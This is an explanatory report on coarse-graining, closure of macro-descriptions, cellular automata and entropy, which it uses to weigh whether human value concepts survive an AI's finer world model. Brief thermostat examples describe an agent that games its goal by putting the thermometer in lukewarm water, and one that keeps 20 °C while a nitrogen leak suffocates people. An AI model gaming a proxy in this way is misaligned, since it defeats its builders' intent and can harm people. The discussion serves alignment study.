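# Coarse-Graining, Effective Theories and the Persistence of Human-Scale Concepts

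## The argument and its terms

Coarse-graining means describing a system by a few quantities and ignoring all differences between detailed states that have the same values for those quantities. Gas laws, weather forecasts and most of engineering rely on it. Coarse descriptions in physics have also proved durable. Engineers continued to design working engines using temperature and pressure after physicists developed statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of bulk matter in terms of its molecules.

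Some writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, draw a conclusion about values from this. People express their values in words such as "person", "promise" and "pain". If these words pick out coarse descriptions as durable as temperature, then an AI system that models the world in much finer detail than humans do should still be able to apply them, and so to act on those values. The inference is easiest to examine where the physics is simple.

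### A room at 20 °C

Suppose someone tells an artificial agent to keep a room at 20 °C. The agent has a world model, an internal description it uses to predict what will happen. At first the model contains only a thermometer reading T, a heater that is on or off, a window that is open or shut, and a few rules for how the heater and window change the reading. The set of entities and variables in a world model is its ontology. The goal is easy to write down in this ontology, for instance as the score U(T) = −|T − 20|, which is highest at 20 and drops by one for each degree of error.

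The agent then learns better physics and replaces its model with one that tracks every molecule of air. A room of fifty cubic metres holds about 10²⁷ molecules, and the new model has six numbers for each, three for position and three for momentum. The agent was instructed to prefer some values of T to others, but T is not one of these numbers, so it is unclear what the goal now refers to.

The example adapts one from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), in which an agent that starts with classical physics must keep a region at a set temperature and then adopts quantum mechanics. De Blanc calls this predicament an ontological crisis. One way to avoid it is to define the goal in terms of the thermometer signal, which the agent will keep receiving whatever it comes to believe about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent's builders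 care about the room, and the signal is only a proxy for it. An agent that cared only about the signal could put the thermometer in a cup of lukewarm water and turn off the heating. So the goal has to be about the air, and the agent needs a way to work out the air's temperature from facts about its molecules.

For a gas near equilibrium there is one. A microstate x is a complete fine-grained state of the system, here the position and momentum of every molecule. From it the agent can calculate

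T(x) = (1 / 3Nk) Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ²

where N is the number of molecules, mᵢ and vᵢ are the mass and speed of molecule i, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The answer comes out in kelvin; 20 °C corresponds to an average energy of motion of about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. After converting to Celsius the agent can feed the result into its old score, and it has a goal again.

The formula discards nearly everything in the microstate. Swapping two identical molecules or reversing every velocity leaves T unchanged. A macrostate is a set of microstates that a description treats as one, such as all the microstates at 20 °C. A coarse-graining is the rule that assigns every possible microstate to exactly one macrostate. (Physicists also use "coarse-graining" more narrowly, for laying a grid over the possible positions and momenta of a single particle.) List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*,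 generalises this to all the sciences by defining a level of description as a way of sorting possibilities into classes. One level is higher than another if its sorting is strictly coarser.

Temperature also supervenes on the molecules, meaning that the temperature cannot differ unless the molecules differ in some way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), the core posit of the approach that descends from Ludwig Boltzmann is that macrostates supervene on microstates in this way, so every microstate has exactly one macrostate. The reverse does not hold, because a great many microstates share each macrostate.

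### The four premises

Writers who rely on the argument tend to give it in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Some macro-level descriptions in physics stay accurate within their range after physicists find a finer theory.
2. Human-scale concepts such as person, promise and pain stand to finer descriptions in the same way.
3. So a more detailed world model can still compute these concepts and predict with them.
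4. Values that people state in predictively usable concepts stay applicable.

The conclusion is that human values remain usable at any resolution.

Premise 1 is modest because it covers only some descriptions, and only within their range of validity, the conditions under which a description stays reliable to a given tolerance. Temperature has such a range. Just after someone opens a window in January, the room contains a cold stream and a warm pocket, so the average over all the molecules is a poor guide to what the air will do next. The premise also does not require that thermodynamics reduces to statistical mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both that claim and the nature of reduction as controversial, but premise 1 can stand either way. *The Plan* (2025), alignment researcher John Wentworth's annual statement of his programme, makes the stronger claim that energy,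 particle count and volume soon become all that any observer, even a superintelligent one, can use to predict a gas.

The argument depends much more on premise 2, and especially on the words "in the same way". On a thin reading, they mean only supervenience, which says that two situations cannot differ in who is in pain without differing somewhere in their physical detail. On a thick reading, they mean that a workable rule connects the fine description to the concept, as one does for temperature, and that the concept then helps to predict. The argument needs the thick reading, but many people would grant only the thin one.

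Even the thin reading needs care, because some properties depend on more than an object's present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy has the same colours, shapes and weight as the original, but it is still a forgery and would fetch much less at auction. Being an El Greco therefore does not supervene on the state of the canvas. The same is true of promises. If a tenant promised last year to heat a room, and both tenant and landlord have since forgotten, the room today could be identical, molecule for molecule, to one about which nobody promised anything. To recover the promise, a model must also include the past and the surroundings, whereas temperature depends only on the present state of the air. Widening the base in this way can repair premise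 2, but the likeness to temperature is already weaker.

Getting from the thin reading to the thick one is harder, and List uses a counting argument to argue that nothing guarantees the step. If there are infinitely many possible fine-grained worlds, there are uncountably many sets of such worlds. A language has only countably many sentences, so almost all of these sets have no sentence that describes them. Given supervenience, a higher-level sentence such as "someone here is in pain" is true in a definite set of fine-grained worlds, but the lower-level language may have no sentence that describes that set.

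The argument is valid, but it shows only that supervenience does not guarantee a translation. It gives no reason to think a translation unlikely for the concepts people use, because people do not pick their concepts at random from all the sets there are. For example, "the air is at 20 °C" describes one such set, and its rule fits on one line. Neil Dewar, Samuel Fletcher and Laurenz Hudetz have found conditions under which supervenience ensures translatability. List replies that the more demanding of their conditions comes close to assuming the bridging laws in question. It therefore remains open whether anyone could write down the rule for pain or for promises.

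The argument also covers only changes in which a world model gains detail. The thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), from the University of Tartu, treats changes of granularity as one broad category among several problems that people had lumped together. The standard human example of an ontological crisis, used in the Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis*, is a believer's loss of faith in God. The believer concludes that something central to the old ontology does not exist. This is not a gain in detail, and premise 1 does not cover such cases.

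### Three senses of "persist"

Calling a concept "usable" or "applicable" can mean several different things. In this report, a concept is recoverable if someone could compute it from the finer model, represented if the finer model actually contains it, and evaluatively adequate if judging by it still gives the right verdicts.

A concept can be recoverable without being represented. The agent with the molecular model might make predictions by simulating every molecule in tiny time steps, without ever averaging anything. Anyone with access to its list of molecules could apply the formula for T, so temperature is recoverable. But no part of the model represents temperature, so the goal can't be connected to the model until somebody supplies the formula.

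Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a reference site about alignment, describes a harder case. An agent is meant to make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It has vast computing power and relies most on the programs that have best predicted its webcam feed so far. Such a program might simulate the surroundings atom by atom, but there is no general rule for getting from an arbitrary successful program to a count of carbon atoms. The programmers know exactly what a diamond is and the predictions are excellent, but they still cannot say where the program represents diamonds, or whether it does at all.

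An agent can also represent a concept that is not evaluatively adequate. For example, an agent with an explicit variable for temperature might hold the air at a steady 20 °C while a leak fills the room with nitrogen. Everything it predicts from the temperature would still come true, and its score would stay at the maximum, even as the people in the room suffocated.

In that case the fault lies with a poor instruction, not with the added detail in the model. But finer detail can also cause trouble, as Arbital shows with carbon-14. An agent that wants diamonds learns nuclear physics and finds atoms that form the same bonds as ordinary carbon but have two extra neutrons. The agent knows everything relevant about these atoms, but physics does not settle whether they count. Chimpanzees raise a similar problem for human values. People who knew every fact about a chimpanzee's frontal cortex, its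 capacity for planning and empathy, and its lack of recursive language could still disagree about whether to care for it as they care for a person. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities has to decide where to draw the line, and that decision is itself an answer to the moral question.

### Which sense each premise needs

Premise 1 requires recoverability, and also that the recovered quantities continue to predict well. Premise 2 requires the same for persons, promises and pain. Premise 3 is about what a detailed model can do, and it follows from the first two premises on the thick reading of "in the same way". It does not follow that such a model will contain the concepts. The brute-force agent is a counterexample, because it satisfies premise 3 for temperature without representing temperature.

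Getting from "can" to "will" requires a further argument, presumably about limits on computing power. According to Arbital, a realistic agent would probably have a map with several levels, thinking about wings when it does aerodynamics and about atoms when it does chemistry. That seems right for wings, but it is less clear whether it extends to the concepts people use to state their values. A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that "love" and "humor" may be natural concepts for humans because of how human minds work, and much less natural for a machine built differently. If so, an AI system could have its own efficient set of coarse concepts that leaves out the ones that matter most to people.

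Premise 4 requires evaluative adequacy, so the word "applicable" can mislead. A concept is applicable in a weak sense if it still yields an answer, and recoverability guarantees that much. The conclusion also requires that people should want the system to act on that answer, which premises 1 to 3 do not address. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, which uses heat as its example, says explicitly that carrying a value over to the finer description is a normative principle, not part of the descriptive theory.

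List formalizes this gap. Let w be a complete description of a world without any values in it, and let f be a function that picks out which worlds are permissible relative to w. The pair (w, f) is then a world with its norms included. In the room, w describes every molecule, and the same w is compatible with an f that permits only 20 °C and with another that permits 16 °C to save fuel. The descriptive world is coarser than the pair, because the pair contains w and also f. So adding physical detail to w cannot single out an f. The gap would close if only one f were possible for each w, but List finds it hard to see why logic would require that.

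A defender of the argument can fairly reply that an agent that serves people has to find out only which f those people hold, not which f is correct. Which f they hold is a fact about them, and it may be as recoverable from a fine model of their brains as temperature is from a fine model of the air. This reply works where people already have a settled view, but it helps much less with cases like the chimpanzee, where the finer description raises a question that they had not considered and may answer differently from one another.

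This matters for AI because people can specify a goal only in an ontology they understand, and a capable system may come to model the world far more finely than they do. The Alignment Forum entry warns that a system could keep using its old goals after they no longer fit its model, and that the change could go unnoticed until something went wrong. This could happen without a discovery in fundamental physics. Arbital points out that a system is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it learns anything new about what they consist of, and a goal written for the old representation would already need translating.

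## Coarse-graining and when grouped states obey their own laws

The formula for T computes a temperature from a list of molecules at a single moment. Premise 1 requires more, because a description that stays accurate has to keep making correct predictions. Many quantities don't support such predictions. For example, whether the number of molecules in the left half of the room is odd or even supervenes on the microstate, just as temperature does, and the rule for computing it is simpler. But molecules constantly cross the middle of the room, so knowing that the number is odd now doesn't help predict whether it will be odd a second later.

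### Evolve, then group

Write f for the coarse-graining, so that f(x) is the macrostate of microstate x, and suppose the microscopic laws turn x into x′ over one step of time. The grouping has closure if there is a law F for macrostates alone such that

f(x′) = F(f(x)) for every microstate x.

The left side evolves the microstate and then groups the result, while the right side groups first and then evolves the macrostate. If the two always agree, someone who knows only the macrostate can predict the next macrostate as well as someone who knows the state of every molecule. The odd-or-even grouping fails because two microstates that both count as odd can lead to different macrostates a moment later, and no F can give both.

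Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, state this condition in the language of category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. They separate the choice of how to group the states from the choice of which law to use for the groups. The two choices may not fit, but when they do, the macro description can be used without the micro one. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that fluid dynamics predicts a flow from bulk properties without tracking any molecule's position or momentum.

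Many models are random, and for these the condition concerns probabilities. In a Markov chain the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), gave the exact condition for closure in this setting, which they called lumpability. Every microstate in a group must have the same total probability of moving to each other group. In symbols, if x and y belong to the same group, then for every group B

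Σ_{z in B} p(x → z) = Σ_{z in B} p(y → z).

A system with three microstates, a₁, a₂ and b, is enough to show how coarse-graining works. Macrostate A contains a₁ and a₂, and macrostate B contains only b.

| Chance that a₁ moves to b | Chance that a₂ moves to b | Chance of leaving A, even mix of a₁ and a₂ | Chance of leaving A, 90% a₁ and 10% a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

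In the first row, A has a law of its own because the system moves from A to B with probability 0.2, whichever microstate in A it occupies. In the second row, the chance of leaving A depends on the microstate, so knowing only that the system is in A is not enough to determine that chance.

The condition compares only totals, so the members of a group may differ in every other way. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, illustrate this with the Ehrenfest model, a standard toy model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step the model picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are in the chamber, so the count obeys its own law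 exactly. With 40 molecules there are about a trillion microstates but only 41 possible counts, and if you know the current count, knowing the microstate doesn't improve your predictions of later counts.

The count obeys its own law because the molecules are interchangeable. If one of them hopped more readily than the others, it would matter which chamber that one was in. Another of the paper's examples, a collection of tiny magnets, depends more on symmetry. Its total energy obeys its own law assuming that any two magnets can swap states without changing the energy. That holds if every magnet interacts equally with every other, but it fails on an ordinary lattice, where each magnet interacts only with its neighbours.

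One of the paper's examples is a simulation of refugees moving between camps. Under suitable conditions the head counts close, meaning that the current counts are enough to predict later ones. A programmer can then simulate the counts directly, and the computation required depends mainly on the number of camps and hardly at all on the number of people. One suitable condition is that a person's chance of leaving depends only on the camp they are in. This condition would fail if people travelled with relatives or set out with a destination in mind, because two camps with equal head counts could then empty at different rates.

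### Memory and approximate closure

When closure fails, the history of the grouped states helps predict what happens next. In the second row of the table, suppose that a₁ and a₂ never turn into each other and that the system is equally likely to enter A in either one. The chance of leaving on the first step is 0.30. Systems in a₂ are more likely to leave, so those that remain are increasingly likely to be in a₁. For a system still in A, the chance of leaving falls to 0.24 on the second step, 0.19 on the third and about 0.10 by the tenth. Someone who sees only A and B would find that the chance of leaving depends on how long the system has been in A, even though each microstate has fixed probabilities throughout. This apparent memory arises because the grouping discards the distinction between a₁ and a₂.

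In the 1960s the physicists Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig worked out the general form of this effect. Their method starts from the full microscopic equations, keeps a few chosen variables, and derives what the discarded ones contribute. For one kept variable Z, the result looks schematically like this:

dZ/dt = (a term in Z now) + ∫ K(s) Z(t − s) ds + noise.

The memory kernel, K(s), measures how strongly the value of Z a time s ago still affects its rate of change. The noise comes from details of the initial microstate that Z leaves out. The full version of the equation exactly rewrites the microscopic laws, so it applies to any choice of Z, good or bad. With a bad choice, the memory term is large and depends on values of Z from far in the past, and using the equation may be no easier than tracking the microstate.

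According to *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025), coarse variables in some biological, cognitive and social systems retain information about past configurations, which can make the resulting theory intractable. Promises, debts and grudges seem to be variables of this kind. The coarse description can still be closed if the relevant part of the past is added to the macrostate. In the three-state example, "in A for the third step running" closes even though "in A" does not. This requires more macrostates, and if the relevant past keeps growing, the coarse description loses much of its advantage.

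A separation of time scales is the usual reason memory can be ignored. Suppose now that a₁ leaves A with probability 0.001 and a₂ with probability 0.005, and that at each step each of them turns into the other with probability 0.4. A system that starts in a₁ has a 0.0010 chance of leaving on the first step, then 0.0026, then 0.0029, then 0.0030, where it stays. The mix inside A evens out within a few steps, while the system remains in A for over 300 steps on average. Kemeny and Snell's condition still fails, but a single number, 0.003, is a good law for almost the whole stay. Air is similar. Each molecule collides billions of times a second while a room takes minutes to cool, so the details that temperature ignores have usually settled long before the temperature changes. (Which variables to keep for a gas is a question for thermodynamics.)

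Liu and Zhang measure how far a grouping falls short by its closure defect, the largest gap, over a stated class of microstates, between what "evolve, then group" gives and what the proposed macro law gives. For the table's second row, the best single number is 0.30, which is wrong by 0.20 in the worst case. In the fast-mixing example, the law "leave with probability 0.003" is badly off for a system that has just started in a₁, but nearly perfect after a few steps. Whether a grouping approximately closes therefore depends on which microstates it has to cover, and this is one way to make "range of validity" precise. The defect also has to be small relative to the length of the prediction. If each step adds an error of up to 0.001, the error after a hundred steps could be as large as 0.1.

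Closure can also be exact for some starting points and fail for others. For example, the leaving probabilities could still be 0.1 and 0.5, but with any system that stays in A or enters it landing on a₁ or a₂ with equal chances. If the system also starts from an even mix, its chance of leaving A is 0.30 at every step. If it starts in a₁, the chance at the first step is different. Mathematicians call closure strong lumpability when it holds from any start and weak lumpability when it holds only from some. The difference matters for an agent because its interventions can put a system into a mix that would never have arisen without them.

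### Getting the macro theory out of the micro model

Lumpability is a condition on the system, while the argument about values concerns an agent's model of the system. Rosas and colleagues help to connect the two. They distinguish three kinds of closure.

A level is informationally closed if the full microscopic past carries no more information about the macro future than the macro past does. This is the kind of closure discussed so far, stated in terms of information. A level is causally closed if the differences between microscopic histories that change the odds for the macro future are exactly the differences visible in the macro history. The paper proves that the two properties are equivalent. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, illustrates causal closure with a computer, where changing the code reliably controls the hardware, whatever the individual electrons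 are doing. However, the causal reading supports claims about what would happen under intervention only if the microscopic description leaves out nothing relevant.

Every process has a smallest model that predicts it as well as possible, called its ε-machine, whose states are groups of past histories that give the same forecast. A macro level is computationally closed if its ε-machine is a coarse-graining of the micro level's ε-machine. A scientist can then simplify the detailed model, or simplify the data and build a model from that, and get the same result. Rosas and colleagues prove that if a macrostate depends only on the present microstate, informational closure guarantees computational closure. The converse fails because a computationally closed level can still omit some microscopic differences that affect its future.

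This supports premise 3. If a human-scale concept closes, there is a map from the states of the best fine-grained model to the states of the best theory in terms of that concept, so the concept and its laws can be recovered from the model. The paper shows that this can fail for an arbitrary grouping, and the best models of the two levels may not correspond at all. Even when the concept closes, the theorem guarantees that a map exists but does not provide it. The theorem also applies to the smallest optimal model, which an agent's actual model may not resemble. Someone would still need to find the map for Arbital's diamond-maker, which uses an arbitrary program to predict its webcam.

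A closed level of description can contain a coarser one that is also closed. Suppose a walker moves at random over a network of communities, where all links within communities have the same strength and all links between them share a weaker one. The walker's current community is then enough to give the probabilities for its next community, and the size of its current community is enough to give the probabilities for the size of the next. More than one vocabulary can therefore describe the same system correctly.

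But closure can be trivial. A grouping that puts every microstate into one group is perfectly closed, because its only macrostate always follows itself. A variable that is pure noise is also perfectly closed, because the past never helps to predict it. *Emergence* says it is unclear how any of these closures relates to novelty, which many people take to be the mark of an emergent level. Rosas and colleagues deal with the trivial cases by treating groupings with the same smallest model as equivalent, which puts pure noise in the same class as the single group. Liu and Zhang require, in addition to closure, that the coarse description improve on the fine one in some respect chosen by the framework's users, such as predictive efficiency. On their account, a system has no best description independent of that choice. Researchers in causal emergence, a programme that Liu and Zhang fit into their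 framework, originally chose groupings by a score that does not include the closure defect, so a high score does not prove closure.

### Cellular automata

Researchers can rarely check every grouping in a real system, but cellular automata are simple enough to search systematically. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every tick, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some produce patterns that look random. Stephen Wolfram, who numbered the rules, conjectured that most of the complicated ones are computationally irreducible, meaning that finding the state after a million ticks takes about a million ticks' worth of computing.

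In a 2004 letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that prediction looks hopeless in a world full of such systems only if we assume people want every detail. They tested whether coarse questions are easier to answer, and gave the full results two years later in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

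Their method applies "evolve, then group" directly. They cut the row into blocks of N cells and chose a rule P that turns each block into one coarse cell. They then ran the automaton for N ticks from every arrangement of three neighbouring blocks. If two arrangements looked the same after grouping but led to different coarse results, P failed and they tried another. For blocks of up to four cells, they checked every P that gives coarse cells two values, which at N = 4 means 65,534 rules, excluding the two that give every block the same value. In a second search, they began by merging just two block patterns, checked for contradictions, and merged more patterns until no contradictions remained.

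They found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Pairs of cells containing no cars, one car or two cars correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam, and these three coarse states follow an exact rule of their own.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. But if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, in which stretches of 1s shrink from the edges at a steady rate. Changing a starting cell without changing any block's value can alter the fine pattern over an ever wider region, yet the coarse pattern stays exactly the same. Closure therefore requires only that hidden differences never affect the coarse level, even if they keep spreading below it, so a chaotic system can still have a coarse description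 that follows its own law.

The evidence on irreducible rules is weaker than the count of 240 suggests. The only elementary rule with a proof of irreducibility is rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it to rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 after one tick. They labelled the five-cell pattern 01010 as 1 and every other five-cell pattern as 0. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so the pattern can occur only in the starting row, and every later coarse row is all 0s. The resulting law is predictable but gives almost no information about the irreducible system. Other coarse-grainings of rule 110 keep far more detail but simplify it very little. With blocks of six cells, the reduction is from 64 block patterns to 63. A more informative case is a 14-state automaton, also capable of any computation, which reduces to a four-state version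 that tracks three kinds of persistent structure. However, the designers of the 14-state automaton had left part of its rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged. They established that a system can have a shortcut at the coarse-grained level even when it has none in full detail, but it is much less clear how often the coarse-grained version is useful.

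The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain were 30, 45, 106, 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They could not tell whether the obstacle was computing power or something deeper. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the search for coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another up to blocks of seven cells, where there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible groupings. The algorithm avoids trying every grouping by abandoning a partial one as soon as it leads to a contradiction. The search still found no coarse-graining for any of the 16 rules. It did find 56 new links between rules, but many led only to rule 0 or rule 255, which turn every cell the same colour. No general method is known for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

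### How special the closed groupings are

For an arbitrary Markov chain, closure happens only by coincidence, unless all the states are in one group or each state is its own group. Any other grouping is closed only if at least one sum of transition probabilities exactly equals another. If the probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of such an equality would be zero.

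The rules of nature are not random draws, and the results on automata give premise 1 some support. With blocks of just two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules to a two-valued automaton. When they drew four-state automata at random, which are the same size as the two-cell block versions, only about one in 16 million had such a coarse-graining. They suggest that the difference comes from simplicity. A short program can generate the enormous rule table for large blocks from the original eight-entry rule, and tables with short descriptions are easier to group. They conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale, but they could not prove this. Part of the trend toward more coarse-grainings at larger scales comes from patterns that never occur, as in rule 110. The trend persisted, however, when they allowed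 only groupings that split the block patterns into equal halves, which excludes the usual method of singling out one missing pattern.

This could encourage a defender of the argument, since physical laws also seem to be local and the same everywhere. But the conjecture is only that some grouping closes, and the argument about values needs particular groupings to close, the ones people already use. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which groupings are valid and that observers can choose only among those. An observer who starts with a vocabulary has less reason to expect its groupings to be valid. Premise 1 therefore covers a special class of groupings, and membership has to be argued for each concept. The proof takes two lines of algebra for the number of molecules in a chamber, but nobody has yet written down the f to which such a proof would apply for pain and promises.

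## Temperature and entropy after statistical mechanics

Half a litre of air contains about 10²² molecules, so specifying its microstate would take about 6 × 10²² numbers. An engineer usually needs only three: the energy E, the volume V and the number of molecules N. This reduction is the best example supporting premise 1, and physicists have studied its limits closely.

### From 10²² molecules to three numbers

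In a sealed, insulated container, the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay fixed, but almost everything else about the microstate keeps changing. Collisions pass energy from molecule to molecule, and even the total momentum changes whenever a molecule bounces off a wall.

Let W be the number of microstates with given values of E, V and N. (Positions and momenta vary continuously, so physicists divide the possibilities into small cells and count the cells.) In a dilute gas each molecule can be anywhere in the container, which makes W proportional to V^N. The number of ways to share out the energy grows roughly as E^(3N/2). Boltzmann's entropy S is proportional to the logarithm of W:

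S = k ln W = k (N ln V + (3N/2) ln E + a term that depends only on N).

Temperature and pressure then follow from how the entropy responds to small changes in energy and volume:

1/T = ∂S/∂E = 3Nk/2E and P/T = ∂S/∂V = Nk/V.

The first equation gives T = 2E/3Nk. This is the formula the agent used for the room at 20 °C, because E is the sum of ½mv² over all the molecules. The second is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT.

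Three totals are enough because the gas looks the same on a large scale in nearly all of the W microstates. When molecules move independently, their random differences mostly cancel, and relative fluctuations fall as 1/√N. The table compares samples of 100 and 10²² molecules of air at 20 °C.

| | 100 molecules | 10²² molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the left half of the container | 50 ± 5 | 5 × 10²¹ ± 5 × 10¹⁰ |
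| Relative fluctuation in that number | 10% | 0.000000001% |
| Temperature according to the formula | 20 ± 24 °C | 20 ± 0.000000002 °C |
| Chance that all are in the left half | about 10⁻³⁰ | about 10 to the power −3 × 10²¹ |

Rizi uses the 1/√N term to determine where temperature applies. The term is negligible for a large sample, but for a small one it is so big that the temperature describes very little.

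### What any observer can predict

John Wentworth also uses the gas as a central example in *The Plan*. He argues that any observer of a real gas starts with some uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, and that every collision multiplies it. Soon the observer's initial knowledge is no longer useful for prediction, apart from quantities that stay constant, such as the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. The best forecast is then the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard statistical spread of molecular velocities, for those three values. Wentworth extends the claim to superintelligent observers because the argument doesn't depend on how the observer thinks.

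Wentworth gives no figures, but a rough estimate is possible. A molecule of air is about 0.35 nanometres across and travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, some 200 times its own width. If an observer's estimate of its direction is off by a tiny angle δ, the predicted position at the next collision is off sideways by 70δ nanometres. The molecule therefore hits the next one at a slightly different point, which changes the angle of the bounce by about 70δ/0.35, or 200δ. An initial error of 10⁻³⁰ radians grows to 2 × 10⁻²⁸ after one collision and 4 × 10⁻²⁶ after two. After about 13 collisions, which take about two billionths of a second, the error is of order one and the observer can no longer tell which way the molecule is going.

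Better measurements hardly help. Knowing the molecule's direction to 60 decimal places instead of 30 would let the observer follow it through only another 13 collisions. Following it for one second would take about 16 billion decimal places, and quantum mechanics rules out even 30.

This strongly supports Wentworth's claim about individual molecules, but "a short time" has to be long enough for a warm pocket of air to spread its energy through the room. Before then, the three totals are not enough, and a good forecast needs the temperature, density and flow of the air at each place. The argument also assumes an observer who measures only once and does not move the molecules.

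### What statistical mechanics changed

The gas laws, thermometer readings and the limits on engine efficiency all remained valid after physicists developed statistical mechanics, but they had to revise their account of what these laws and quantities are.

The second law of thermodynamics originally ruled out any decrease in the entropy of an isolated system. In statistical mechanics such a decrease is possible but, for a large system, extremely improbable. According to *The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992), J. Willard Gibbs understood this by the mid-1870s. He reasoned that the molecules of two mixed gases might by chance all return to their original sides. Boltzmann later used Gibbs's sentence about impossibility being "reduced to improbability" as the motto for a volume of his lectures on gases.

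Decreases in entropy are improbable in large systems but become common in systems with few enough moving parts. In *Experimental demonstration of violations of the second law of thermodynamics*, Wang, Sevick and colleagues (2002) observed such decreases by tracking a single bead in water. Physics World's *Small systems defy second law* describes the set-up. The team put about 100 latex beads, each 6.3 micrometres across, into a water-filled cell on a microscope stage and trapped one of them with a focused laser. They moved the stage back and forth through 540 cycles, so that the water dragged on the bead, and recorded the bead's position 1,000 times a second. They used these positions, the laser power and the drag to calculate the forces on the bead and the entropy it produced.

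Drag normally turns work into heat, which produces entropy. But water molecules also hit the bead at random, and sometimes they push it against the drag, so that heat from the water briefly does work on the bead. Over periods of about a tenth of a second, some trajectories consumed entropy. The proportion fell as the periods grew longer, and the team saw none beyond two seconds.

The results closely matched a simulation of the fluctuation theorem, which compares the chance of consuming an amount of entropy A with the chance of producing the same amount. In units of Boltzmann's constant, the theorem has the form

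P(−A) / P(A) = e^(−A).

Consuming one unit of entropy is therefore about 37% as likely as producing one. For ten units the ratio is about 1 in 22,000. Entropy production adds up over time, so the longer a trajectory is, the less likely it is to end with a net decrease.

Other physicists objected to the word "violations" in the title, because the statistical second law concerns averages and allows entropy to decrease in single runs. Granger (2015) notes that the physicist Leo Szilard had already made this point in 1925. *Fluctuations and Irreversibility* (Carberry, Reid and colleagues, 2004) quotes a similar remark by Boltzmann about bodies that contain very few molecules. The experiment is better evidence about where the second law applies than about any failure within that range.

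The concept of temperature changed too. The formula based on molecular speeds works for a dilute gas, but not for the light inside a hot oven, which has a temperature but no molecules. The oven walls absorb and emit photons, so the photon number N is not fixed and is not an independent variable. The definition 1/T = ∂S/∂E, where S is entropy and E is energy, covers both the gas and the light. An agent that had translated "temperature" into the molecular formula would have to revise that translation once its goals involved radiation.

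Entropy changed the most. Rudolf Clausius defined differences in entropy by adding up heat divided by temperature along a reversible path. Jaynes points out that the number of molecules stays fixed on such a path, so the definition leaves open how entropy depends on that number. Boltzmann defined entropy by counting microstates. Gibbs defined it as −k∫ρ ln ρ, where ρ is a probability density over microstates. Under the exact microscopic laws, this quantity never changes. Gibbs compared the density to a drop of ink in water, which stretches into ever finer threads that spread through the glass while its total volume stays the same.

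Gibbs obtained an entropy that rises by averaging the density within small cells, which blurs its fine threads into a uniform spread. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) explains that Liouville's theorem, which implies that the fine-grained entropy stays constant, does not hold for the averaged density. It also reports the objection that the averaging introduces a difference between past and future that was not there before. The philosopher of physics Katie Robertson accepts part of this objection. In *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy* (2018), she notes that evolving the density backwards and averaging at each step would make entropy rise into the past, and that physicists choose the forward version by hand.

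Statistical mechanics also showed that what people loosely call the second law includes two different claims. BSPS's *Time, and Time Again*, in which Robertson summarises her work, distinguishes them. The "minus first law" is that a system left alone settles into a unique equilibrium. The second law proper is that certain transitions between equilibrium states are impossible without a compensating change in the environment. The observer becomes relevant with the second law, because it concerns what anyone can make a gas do rather than what the gas does by itself.

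### Two kinds of argon

Suppose a wall divides a container into equal halves, each holding half a mole of gas at the same temperature and pressure, and someone removes the wall. If the gases are different, the entropy rises by R ln 2, where R is the gas constant, or about 5.8 joules per kelvin, however slight the difference between them. If the gases are the same, the entropy does not rise. This sudden drop from 5.8 to zero is called the Gibbs paradox.

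Jaynes uses an invented case to argue that there is nothing paradoxical about the entropy of mixing depending on which differences physicists can detect. He supposes that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which differ only in that A2 dissolves in an undiscovered element, "Whifnium", and A1 does not. Before Whifnium is discovered, no one can separate the two kinds or detect their mixing. Physicists who assign zero entropy to the mixing correctly predict every measurement they can make.

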